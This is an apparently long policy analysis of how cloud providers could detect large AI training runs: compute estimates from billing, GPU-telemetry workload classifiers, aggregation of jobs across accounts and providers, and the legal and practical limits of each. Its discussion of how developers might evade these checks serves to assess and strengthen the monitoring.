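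Inference can add any amount of compute to a customer's total. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training, so a developer that served Llama to users would match the compute of its pre-training after about 47 trillion tokens. This would probably take more chip-hours than the training did, since chips tend to achieve lower utilization when they generate text.

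Developers can separate these activities far more easily than providers can. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every job in a database, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and whether the job was research, inference or monitoring. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI research, but it would also supply the main information missing from a provider's estimate. Dean and Larsen warn that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, and argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. A provider without such a log would have to classify the jobs from hardware readings.

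The next table applies some of these assumptions to a single bill for 30.84 million H100-hours. In the last two rows, the bill covers all the customer's work, and the final run accounts for half or a quarter of the operations.

| Assumption about the same bill | Operations in the final run |
|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic at peak, all in one run | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit arithmetic at peak, all in one run | 1.1 × 10^26 |
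| 8-bit arithmetic at 34%, all in one run | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit arithmetic at 34%, all in one run | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit arithmetic at 34%, half in the final run | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit arithmetic at 34%, a quarter in the final run | 9.3 × 10^24 |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. The first two rows are limits that no real run would reach, but even the other four range from just below 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25. If the customer had used the chips only for inference, the correct figure would be zero.

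### Using the estimate to trigger customer checks

Egan and Heim use the estimate to decide when a provider should look more closely at a customer, so it does not need to be precise. In their scheme, a customer whose compute passes the threshold would have to prove its identity, name its owners and explain in general terms what it wants the compute for. They suggested starting with a threshold at the level of the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, and reviewing it regularly as algorithms improved.

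Many customers specify how much compute they want when they sign the contract, so the provider can do the check before work begins. Others buy more as they go. For these customers, Egan and Heim recommend that the provider keep a running total, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without having completed the check.

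The larger the cluster, the less time the warnings give the provider. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the customer has 16,384 H100s running at 34% utilization. The run's total compute reaches 50% of the threshold on day 11, 80% on day 17 and the threshold itself on day 21 or 22, so the provider has about four days after the second warning to finish its check. With 100,000 H100s, it would have less than 17 hours, so a warning based on a percentage is of little use for the largest clusters.

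Egan and Heim expect customers to negotiate orders of that size with a sales team, so the provider would know about the customer well before the first warning. The warnings are more useful for a customer that starts with a modest cluster and repeatedly extends its contract.

The provider also has to decide which estimate should trigger the warnings. If it assumes that the chips run at their 16-bit peak instead of at 34% of it, the customer with 16,384 H100s reaches 50% of the threshold on day 4 and the full threshold on day 8. This would trigger more unnecessary checks. An unnecessary identity check is a minor burden, since the customer only has to supply documents that its bank has probably already requested. The peak estimate would be a worse basis for reporting a customer to the government, because a false alarm could reveal confidential business information and damage the provider's relationship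 with the customer.

Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases because frontier developers use vastly more compute than other customers, so most accounts should fall far below the threshold or well above it from the start. They base this on the general pattern of AI spending and did not test it against billing data, but the claim is plausible for most of a provider's customers.

For accounts far below the threshold, this method can rule out a crossing on the provider's own chips. Even at its 8-bit peak, an H100 would need about 1.4 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, and 14 million to perform 10^26. A customer that has used fewer H100 hours than the relevant threshold requires cannot have reached it on the provider's H100s, whatever software it ran. The customer could still have done part of the training elsewhere, which the provider could detect only by combining usage across accounts.

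Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast a customer is computing as well as how much it has computed in total. A customer that rents 38,000 H100s for 30 days at 34% utilization performs a third of 10^26 operations. At that rate, it would reach 10^26 in 90 days, and the provider can measure the rate in the first week.

Above the limit, the method shows only that the customer had enough capacity to cross the threshold, not that a run did so. Heim and colleagues treat that capacity as possible grounds for a closer investigation.

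### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outsiders have long used the same arithmetic to estimate the training compute of models whose developers publish no figures. Unlike a provider, they must guess the chips and hours as well as the utilization. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave them a way to check some of their estimates. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the models under 10^26 include some that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes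 post-training.

Nesov's comment shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. He had guessed that Anthropic trained one of its Opus models with 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, using the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After Kaplan's statement, he thought it more likely that Anthropic had used 16-bit arithmetic and the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. Halving the chips halves the estimate, and changing the number format halves it again, to about 7.5 × 10^25. Both estimates are guesses, and Anthropic has not published a figure for that model. A provider with perfect records of chips and hours could still be off by a factor of two if it assumed the wrong number format.

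Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, although McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most others. The lower threshold would also reduce by a factor of ten the number of chip-hours below which a provider can rule out a customer, so the provider would have to look more closely at more customers.

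For the largest developers, an account's total compute is a poor guide to whether any one training run crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would buy about 3.3 billion H100-hours. At 34% utilization, these would yield about 4 × 10^27 operations in three months, or 40 times 10^26. The real figure depends on prices and on which chips Anthropic used, and the company divides its work between providers. But even a tenth of that total would be four times 10^26, and Anthropic trained most of its models that year with less than 10^26 operations each.

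## Telling training from other work by chip telemetry

To find out how much of a customer's compute went into training, a provider has to tell training apart from other work. Heim and colleagues call this workload classification, which means sorting jobs into categories, such as training or inference, without looking at the customer's code or data. It relies mainly on telemetry, meaning routine hardware readings such as power draw, memory use and temperature.

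### The physical trace of training

Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and a parameter update, and a run repeats this step many thousands of times. Because the steps are so similar, power draw tends to stay high and fairly constant, with small, regular dips while chips wait for one another. A chatbot's load usually varies more because it depends on how many people are using the chatbot.

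Training takes about three times as much computing per token as inference because it adds a backward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that a developer can't avoid the extra energy use without giving up the parameter updates that make the job training. But a provider doesn't see how many tokens a chip processes, so total energy use doesn't distinguish training from inference. A chip drawing full power could use the same energy to train on one million tokens as to process three million while answering questions.

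Memory use can also help identify training. During training, a chip stores the model's parameters, the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the pending changes to the parameters. The software claims most of this memory in the first few steps, after which memory use levels off. Inference needs less memory for a model of the same size, but its memory use can also level off if the software reserves memory in advance.

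Chips that train one model together must also exchange data at every step. In one common method, each chip stores only a share of the parameters, so it collects the missing ones from the other chips before each calculation and sends its results back. This produces bursts of traffic in time with the training steps. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the internet, whereas a chatbot receives questions and sends answers all day.

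None of these signs is conclusive at a single moment. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 NVL and measured how many operations the chip performed per byte moved from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range they had found for training. Some of the closest matches came from language models processing a user's prompt, which involves heavy arithmetic on many tokens at once. A classifier therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

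### Classifiers before 2026

Researchers first built such classifiers to help supercomputing centres run efficiently. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) published detailed monitoring logs from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) then released data on 3,430 labelled jobs from the cluster for others to identify using seven GPU readings, including power, temperature and memory use. The jobs covered 26 types of neural network and ran on servers with two V100 GPUs each.

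Tang and colleagues' best random-forest classifier identified the type of network correctly 93% of the time from one minute of readings in the middle of a job. The first minute was less useful, probably because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised accuracy to just over 95% by dividing each job into short periods and using the average or the variability of the readings in each.

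That 95% measures how well a classifier can tell one kind of training from another, not training from inference, since Tang and colleagues describe the labelled jobs as AI training jobs. Weiss and colleagues also appear to have split the data by chip rather than by job. If so, the classifier could have learned from one chip's record and been tested on a nearly identical record from another chip in the same job, which would make the task easier.

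Heim and colleagues cite the 95% result but give three reasons it might not carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and datasets were more uniform than a provider's customers would use. They also tested few types and sizes of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

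### The 2026 test on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari partly addressed the first two doubts and tested the distinction that matters for compute thresholds. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that advocates international limits on AI development, and Tajdari is at the University of Virginia. They presented the work, which their project page dates to June 2026, at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

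They used nine readings that NVIDIA's management software, NVML, can supply once a second:

- how much of the time the chip and its memory were busy (two readings)
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the cores and the memory (two readings)
- the data sent to and received from the rest of the server (two readings)

Collecting these did not measurably slow the job, and none of them reveals the customer's code or data.

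Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on six data-centre GPUs, from the A100 to the B200, and three consumer GPUs, using about 117 GPU-hours. Training made up 867 of the runs, including some on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Another 352 were inference, mostly with language models, and the remaining 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. The average run lasted less than three minutes, whereas Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B took about 78 days. The data therefore contains far more workloads starting up, relative to steady running, than a provider would see.

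The classifier divides each run into overlapping 30-second windows and calculates 166 features for each, such as average power, how regularly power rises and falls, and how quickly memory use levels off. A random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, then estimates the probability that the window shows training. A simpler method, which only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% accuracy, so combinations of readings carry useful information.

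The random forest correctly classified 98.2% of windows from runs left out of its own training data. It recognised 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate). The paper describes the 98.2% inconsistently, both as a result for the whole collection and as a baseline without disguised runs. The test covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included disguised ones.

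| What was new to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The run | 98.2% |
| The workload, undisguised | 97.6% on average |
| The GPU model | 99.4% to 100% |
| The method of disguise | 95.2% on average |
| The method of disguise, hardest cases | 43% to 87% |

To test the classifier on new hardware, Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model at a time and built the classifier from data on the other eight. It was 100% accurate on eight of the nine models. For the B200, the newest data-centre chip in the test, the paper gives 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another. Because the other GPUs had run many of the same workloads, the test shows that the classifier can handle an unfamiliar chip, but not that it can handle unfamiliar software at the same time. Variety in the data also mattered, since classifiers built from a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

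Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as other work. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari improved the disguises and the classifier in turn. They then tested the classifier on each type of disguise after removing that type from its training data. The 95.2% average leaves out the hardest cases, for which the results ranged from 43% to 87%. A provider could therefore place considerable trust in the classifier when customers have no reason to hide, but could not treat the absence of a flag as proof that a skilled and determined customer was not training.

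### The cost of more detailed readings

In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) take a more intrusive approach. They use Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA profiler that engineers use to examine individual pieces of GPU code. According to Rahman and Tajdari, this adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time, which would have stretched Meta's 78-day run to between almost three years and more than eleven. A provider could not use such a tool continuously on a customer's cluster.

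Wave, though, is meant to check whether a model running inference is at least, or at most, as large as someone claims, according to the project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*. The minimum-size test uses data from only two generated tokens, so a slow profiler matters less for an occasional spot check. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy, but this isn't directly comparable with their own 98.2% because the tasks differ.

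A provider cannot tell a model's size from NVML readings. If it could measure the size during training, it would have N, one of the two quantities in the 6 × N × D formula. But Xu and colleagues built Wave for inference, and a provider would need the customer's cooperation to interrupt a training run with a profiler.

### How many flags would be right

The share of flagged customers who are training models depends on how many of the provider's customers train models, so it can differ from the 98.2% accuracy.

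Suppose a provider monitors 1,000 customers, 20 of whom are training models, and classifies each customer once. With 98.9% recall and a 3.06% false positive rate, it would flag about 20 customers who are training and about 30 who are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 customers training | about 20 | about 0 |
| 980 customers not training | about 30 | about 950 |

In the example, where 2% of customers are training, only about 40% of the flags are correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier labelled as training were training, but their error rates imply that training made up about 54% of all the windows. For 90% of the flags in the example to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2%.

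The provider can make a larger share of its flags correct by counting chips and hours first. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 customers rent enough capacity to approach a compute threshold, including all 20 that are training models. Applied only to these 50, the classifier still flags about 20 customers correctly but only one wrongly, so about 96% of the flags are right. The provider also avoids monitoring 950 customers who could not have crossed the threshold.

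It could also require a higher probability before flagging a customer, which would reduce false alarms but miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud providers to prefer this setting, and a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a lower threshold.

The example is simplified, because the published error rates apply to 30-second windows, not to customers. A day contains 2,880 non-overlapping windows, so at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a customer that never trained anything would trigger about 88 false flags a day for each chip. A provider would have to combine many windows, for example by flagging a customer only if most windows over a week looked like training.

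This would remove almost all of the errors if they were spread randomly, but they may cluster in particular programs. An inference program that resembles training could be misclassified in nearly every window, and a month of readings would not correct the error. A provider would need to measure error rates for whole jobs, on its own customers' software, before relying on the classifier for reports to a government.

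### From eight chips to a frontier cluster

Rahman and Tajdari tested single servers with up to eight GPUs. Meta's 16,384 GPUs would fill 2,048 such servers, joined by a network that the test did not include. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because so many chips have to communicate at every step. This is plausible, but the test supports it only indirectly. They report that the classifier learned to recognise the exchange of parameters between GPUs. None of its nine readings measures traffic on the direct links between GPUs, so it must have relied on side effects of that traffic in those readings.

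The choice of non-training workloads is a more serious limitation. The tests did not include large data-processing jobs or inference for many users at once, such as running a popular chatbot. Customers that rent thousands of chips without training on them probably use many for such work, so the false-positive rate among the largest customers could be well above or below 3.06%.

The training runs Rahman and Tajdari list also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from scores for them. They cover ordinary supervised training, several ways of spreading training across chips, and fine-tuning. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily after pre-training. Generating the answers is inference, so a classifier might label much of such a run as inference even where a law counts all of it as training.

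All nine GPU models came from NVIDIA. A provider that rents out Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips would have to build and test its own classifier, using whatever readings those chips supply.

Even a perfect classifier would show only that a chip was training something, whether that meant fine-tuning a small model or pre-training a large one. It would not measure the number of operations or show whether two chips, or two months of work, contributed to the same model. The provider could add up the operations each chip performed while it appeared to be training, but the total would cover all of the customer's training, so it would only be an upper limit on the compute used in any one run.

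Classification errors affect that total as well. If 10% of a customer's chip time goes to training, the classifier will label about 12.6% of it as training: 9.9% correctly, plus 2.7% from other work. A provider that knows the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (labelled share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (12.6 − 3.06) ÷ (98.9 − 3.06), or about 10%. The correction works only if the error rates from the test also hold for that customer's software.

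The amount of inference misclassified as training would be too small to matter for most customers, but for the very largest it could exceed a threshold on its own. The spending Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic would buy roughly 4 × 10^27 operations in a quarter. If a customer used that much compute entirely for inference, a false-positive rate of 3.06% would make about 1.2 × 10^26 operations look like training.

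### Whether the provider can read the chips

Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. The provider could then take the readings without the customer's help. But this assumption often doesn't hold when a customer rents whole GPUs.

A provider can assign an entire GPU to a customer's virtual machine, an arrangement called pass-through. Only the driver inside that machine then controls the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance*, the provider can't monitor such a GPU's performance from the hypervisor, and NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool can read it only from within the customer's machine. Heim and colleagues' suggestion to take readings from the hypervisor on virtualised servers therefore doesn't work for these GPUs.

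Some providers therefore collect GPU readings through a program, called an agent, inside the customer's machine. Crusoe's *Virtual Machines Metrics* describes an agent that must be installed on each virtual machine and collects readings every 60 seconds. At that rate, half of all 30-second windows would contain no reading, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test a classifier on such sparse data. Google Cloud's *Monitoring GPU performance on Linux VMs* likewise tells users to install the GPU drivers and an agent themselves.

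Providers can design a service to give themselves more access to chip readings. Google automatically collects readings from its TPUs and their host machines, according to Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs*. Google Cloud's *GCE GPU monitoring guide* states that Google also collects data on communication between GPUs by default, to help find slow or stuck ones. These readings could help identify large training runs, although Google collects them for maintenance.

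A provider can trust telemetry from an agent inside the customer's machine only as far as it trusts the customer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. On a bare metal server, the customer has that control.

The provider may still be able to collect telemetry through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in most data-centre servers. It has its own network connection, and technicians use it for remote repairs. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) note in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that it can normally give access to GPU temperatures and performance counters. A provider could in principle use it even on a bare metal server, because it works independently of the customer's operating system.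 However, it might not supply all nine readings every second, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test their classifier on its data.

Confidential computing blocks much of the provider's access to chip telemetry by encrypting a customer's work so that the provider can run the machine without seeing inside it. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that, in full confidential mode, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs disable their performance counters because these could reveal what the chip is doing. The GPUs also limit the management controller to basic information about the card's health. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt traffic between chips in the same server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) finds that software and configuration changes can remove most of the slowdown that confidential computing causes for inference, so more customers may turn it on for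 ordinary privacy reasons.

The provider can still measure each server's power draw and the amount of traffic between servers, even if it can't read the data. In one of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, a smart plug measured the power draw of a desktop computer while the GPU reported its own. During 13 ordinary workloads, the two measurements had a correlation of about 0.9. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers for scientific computing that reached about 95% accuracy from power draw alone. Rahman and Tajdari did not try to separate training from inference using only power measured outside the chip, so the accuracy of this fallback is unknown.

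Rahman and Tajdari describe their result as a minimum, reasoning that a provider with more information could only do better. But a provider that rents out whole machines, or whose customers use confidential computing, may have less information than they did. Such a provider could require a monitoring agent for very large rentals. To trust the agent on a machine the customer controls, it would need the safeguards Rahman and Tajdari recommend: readings that software can't alter, a signed connection from the chip to whoever checks them, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Monfared and colleagues note that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy, tamper-evident way to monitor their own use.

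## Adding up work across accounts and providers

A provider that counts the operations on one account may count only part of a training run, because developers often spread their work across accounts and providers, most of them for ordinary reasons. Wasserkrug and Osogami (2023) note in *Who Benefits from a Multi-Cloud Market?* that companies use several clouds to take advantage of different capabilities and costs. A developer might also open a separate account for each team, or turn to a second provider when the first has no chips left to rent. Heim and colleagues mention that Anthropic works with both Amazon and Google. Meta's head of infrastructure says in SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ Quotes* that the company relies on its own clusters as well as cloud providers.

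Banks have a similar problem with cash. A US bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and it must add together any transactions it knows one person made on the same day. All banks send these reports to the same government office, which can compare them. Splitting a transaction to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was earned legally.

Adding up a customer's computing work would be harder for a cloud provider than adding up a customer's transactions is for a bank. A bank knows the exact dollar amounts and only has to combine one day's transactions, while a provider would have to estimate operations and add them up over the months that a training run lasts. The provider would also have to work out which jobs belong together, because two jobs by the same developer may be unrelated, whereas two payments by the same person clearly count toward that person's total.

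### Sorting the jobs and adding them together

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to do the adding. Fist also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, and the method builds on that work. It is meant to catch a run that a developer has divided into consecutive jobs, divided among jobs that run at the same time, or disguised as something else. Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

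- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without looking at the customer's code or data.
- Providers can establish who their customers are.
- Providers can report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. A typical run takes about 100 days.

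Their first algorithm sorts jobs into three classes. The provider asks the customer what a job is for and counts it as "training" if the customer says it is. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with fixed limits: the total operations the rented chips could perform, the rate in operations per second, and the bandwidth between nodes. A job that reaches all three limits counts as "training", one that reaches one or two as "potentially training", and one that reaches none as "non-training".

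For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations at this stage, because several smaller jobs might belong to one run. An H100 cluster running at its dense 16-bit peak performs that many in about 280,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $840,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The bandwidth limit is comparable to the speed of the best connections between GPUs. Most clusters built for AI have fast networks, so even a short job on a few servers could count as possible training. Counting such a job does little harm by itself, because the provider flags customers only after adding up the jobs.

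The second algorithm checks each customer separately, looking at every period between the start of the customer's earliest job and the end of its latest. For jobs that follow one another, the provider adds up the operations and divides the total by their combined time to get a rate. It adds up jobs that run at the same time only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. It then repeats the test for combinations of consecutive and simultaneous jobs. If any total reaches the legal threshold, or any rate reaches the rate limit, the provider marks the customer "to be inspected".

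Seferis and Fist would set the data limit by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of times training updates it, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. A model with a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so 500,000 updates would come to a million terabytes. A thousandth of that is 1,000 terabytes. Few customers move that much data between clouds, though a company copying a large video archive might.

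Training runs are much harder to disguise when the provider sorts jobs by size than when it uses a telemetry classifier, which looks for the pattern of training. Adding false activity to a job can only raise its total, rate and bandwidth, so a customer cannot make 20,000 rented chips look like 200. Sorting by size also works on bare metal servers, where chip readings may be unavailable, because the provider can get most of what it needs from billing records and its own network.

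The algorithms would need some changes before a provider could use them. The second takes running or scheduled jobs as input, but to add up consecutive jobs, a provider must also keep records of finished ones. Given the assumption about training time, the provider would have to keep these records for at least 18 months. The algorithm also doesn't check whether consecutive jobs contribute to the same model. A customer that trained a hundred unrelated models one after another, each with 10^24 operations, would reach the same total of 10^26 as a customer that trained one large model in a hundred stages, so an inspector would have to tell the two apart.

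### Why the rate matters as well as the total

Splitting a training run into consecutive parts shortens each part but doesn't reduce the rate of computation. Suppose a developer trains on 38,000 H100s at 34% utilization and reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations after 90 days, having spent 30 days with each of three providers. Even if each provider assumed its chips ran at peak speed, it would count only 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. But each would also see a cluster with a peak rate of 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second, the same as if the whole run had stayed with one provider. Each provider could therefore notice the rate without knowing about the other two.

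Simultaneous jobs may each run slowly while their combined rate is high. Detecting this requires adding their rates together, which takes shared records if the jobs are with different providers.

A developer could still stay under the rate limit by training slowly. Seferis and Fist would set the limit low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three to four years. They regard that delay as "effectively safe", because by then the frontier would have advanced and regulators would have had time to respond.

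The limit follows from the legal threshold of 10^26 operations and the three years allowed. Three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so reaching the threshold takes an average of 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second. About 1,070 H100s can achieve that at peak.

| Time to reach the threshold | H100s needed at peak for 10^26 | H100s needed at peak for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 11,700 | 1,170 |
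| 18 months | 2,140 | 210 |
| 3 years | 1,070 | 110 |
| 4 years | 800 | 80 |

These chip counts are far below that of a frontier cluster. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 times the three-year figure of 1,070 H100s for 10^26, and that run fell short of 10^26. A customer that kept 1,070 H100s busy at a more realistic 34% of peak would need almost nine years to reach 10^26. With a threshold of 10^25, the method would flag a customer with 14 ordinary eight-chip servers.

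The safety argument also depends on how much algorithms improve during those three years. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU threshold. The slow developer would be behind the frontier, but its model might be no less dangerous than it would have been three years earlier. In the meantime, many others could have trained an equivalent model without reaching any limit. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, written for RAND, a US research organisation, Sytsma (2026) uses an economic model to make a similar point, that more actors have a reason to acquire an ability as the cost of reproducing it falls. Seferis and Fist recommend revising the limits regularly. Lowering them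 would catch more of these developers and also many more ordinary customers.

### Who would inspect the flagged customers

Seferis and Fist would rather raise a false alarm than miss a run. They assume that false alarms do little harm, since only a few companies can pay for frontier training, which they estimate costs around $100 million and rising. But renting 1,070 H100s costs only about $28 million a year at $3 per GPU-hour, and many companies that will never train a frontier model spend that much. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) report in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* that startups valued at over $1 billion now commonly have thousands of GPUs running day and night. Those GPUs are NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which are faster than H100s, so a customer would need fewer of them to reach the limit.

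Providers could easily avoid some of these flags. The rate test sets no minimum duration, so a customer could trigger it by renting 1,070 H100s for a day, even though the cluster could perform less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations in that time. If the provider also required a total of 10^24 operations, it would not flag customers who kept such a cluster for less than about 11 days. It could also use chip telemetry to exclude customers who appear to be running only inference. Customers who train mid-sized models all year would still be flagged, and nobody has published a count of how many there are.

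The paper mentions inspection by a regulator but does not name one or say what the inspector could demand. For the United States, Egan and Heim proposed giving the Department of Commerce the staff and expertise to design, run and enforce a customer-checking scheme. A regulator with a few dozen staff could look closely at the handful of developers with tens of thousands of chips, but it would struggle to do the same for every startup with a thousand.

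The provider could make the first enquiries itself, since its sales staff already know the largest customers. A phone call might establish that a customer runs a video service. But the provider earns tens of millions of dollars from such a customer and has little reason to press it. Further study of the bill would not settle a doubtful case either, because usually only the developer has records showing whether the jobs belong to one model.

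### How many providers would have to report

The assumption that fewer than ten providers matter is reasonable for the largest clusters. In *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) counted more than 100 companies renting out GPUs in March 2025. They judged that, apart from the hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google), only CoreWeave had experience of running clusters of more than 10,000 H100s reliably. More providers may have gained that experience since. By November 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) was tracking 209 providers, and the best-rated of the newer GPU clouds had booked nearly $400 billion of future work in about seven months.

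The assumption holds much less well for the rate limit, because a cluster of 1,070 H100s is a tenth the size of those in Patel and colleagues' comparison, and far more companies can supply one. If only the ten largest providers reported, a developer could avoid being reported, intentionally or not, by training with an eleventh.

Seferis and Fist write that the precise number of providers is not significant. That is true of the arithmetic, because a computer can add 200 reports as easily as ten, but it would be harder to get 200 companies in many countries to keep comparable records. Patel and colleagues found many newer providers without even basic security certification, and there is little reason to expect their record-keeping to be better. Cloud records would also leave out any part of a run that a developer carries out in its own data centre.

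### Recognising the same customer twice

The adding algorithm starts from a customer's identity, so it can combine two accounts only if the provider knows that they belong to the same developer. Seferis and Fist assume that providers will know this because they already collect identity details, but customers can falsify these details more easily than any other records. If a developer appears in the records as two unrelated companies, the provider gets a separate total for each, which is accurate for that company but lower than the developer's combined total.

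An honest developer can cause the same error by renting through a subsidiary in one country and a parent company in another, or through a reseller that appears on the bill in its place. The 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have helped by requiring providers to identify a customer's beneficial owners. Providers would also need rules for deciding whose total a job counts toward. For example, a fund's 30% stake in each of five AI companies is not enough alone to treat their combined compute as one training run.

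Replacing names with identifiers protects privacy but makes it harder to match customers across providers. If each provider invents its own identifiers, nobody can tell that customer 4417 at one provider is customer 902 at another. Providers would all have to use the same identifier for the same legal person, so someone would have to maintain a common register and decide which companies count as a single customer.

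Resellers can make a developer's total too high. If one provider rents 5,000 chips from another and then rents them to a developer, both providers may report the same work, which would then be counted twice. A central body would need to know which provider owned the chips to remove the duplicate.

### Sharing the records

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that reporting between providers only partly exists and that the main obstacles are political and legal. The US think tank CNAS wrote in June 2026 that American cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share information about them with the government. It thought providers probably gather some information on their largest customers anyway, but did not consider this a substitute for a structured system.

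The paper suggests that providers might exchange records voluntarily until a regulator exists, but this seems unlikely to work well among the largest ones. Google and Amazon train their own models, and they could use a dated list of a rival's clusters to estimate when its next model was due and how large it might be. A central body that received every report and returned only a flag would avoid most of this problem. However, it would hold the whole industry's training schedules, which would make it a very attractive target for spies.

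Central reporting also raises a constitutional question in the United States. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that courts may treat a provider as a government agent if it has no independent purpose for monitoring its customers. The Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches would then apply to its monitoring. Providers count chips and hours for billing, so those records should be safer from this objection than readings collected only for a regulator. Sharing records across borders faces further legal limits. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites ITIF for the view that even identity checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy rules.

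### Feasibility on paper and the RAND model

Seferis and Fist argue that detection is feasible. They list the ways a developer might split a run and reason that, if their assumptions hold, the algorithms would catch each one. They ran no experiment, so the rate of false alarms on a provider's records is unknown. Public datasets of cloud jobs could not be used to measure it because, as they point out, these do not represent frontier training. A large provider could learn a good deal about the rate by applying the algorithms to its past bills and counting the flags. Seferis and Fist also acknowledge that the method would fail if a run could be split into jobs that exchange almost no data.

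*Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance* (Moon et al., 2025), another RAND study, is less optimistic about relying on counts of operations. It found that monitoring by operation thresholds alone may miss training. Its game-theoretic model treats monitoring as a contest in which each side chooses its strategy based on the other's likely response. A fixed list of evasion methods cannot capture this, because a developer that knows the rules can look for whatever they cover least well. Because the finding comes from a model, it does not show how often real developers evade thresholds or how often real providers would miss them.

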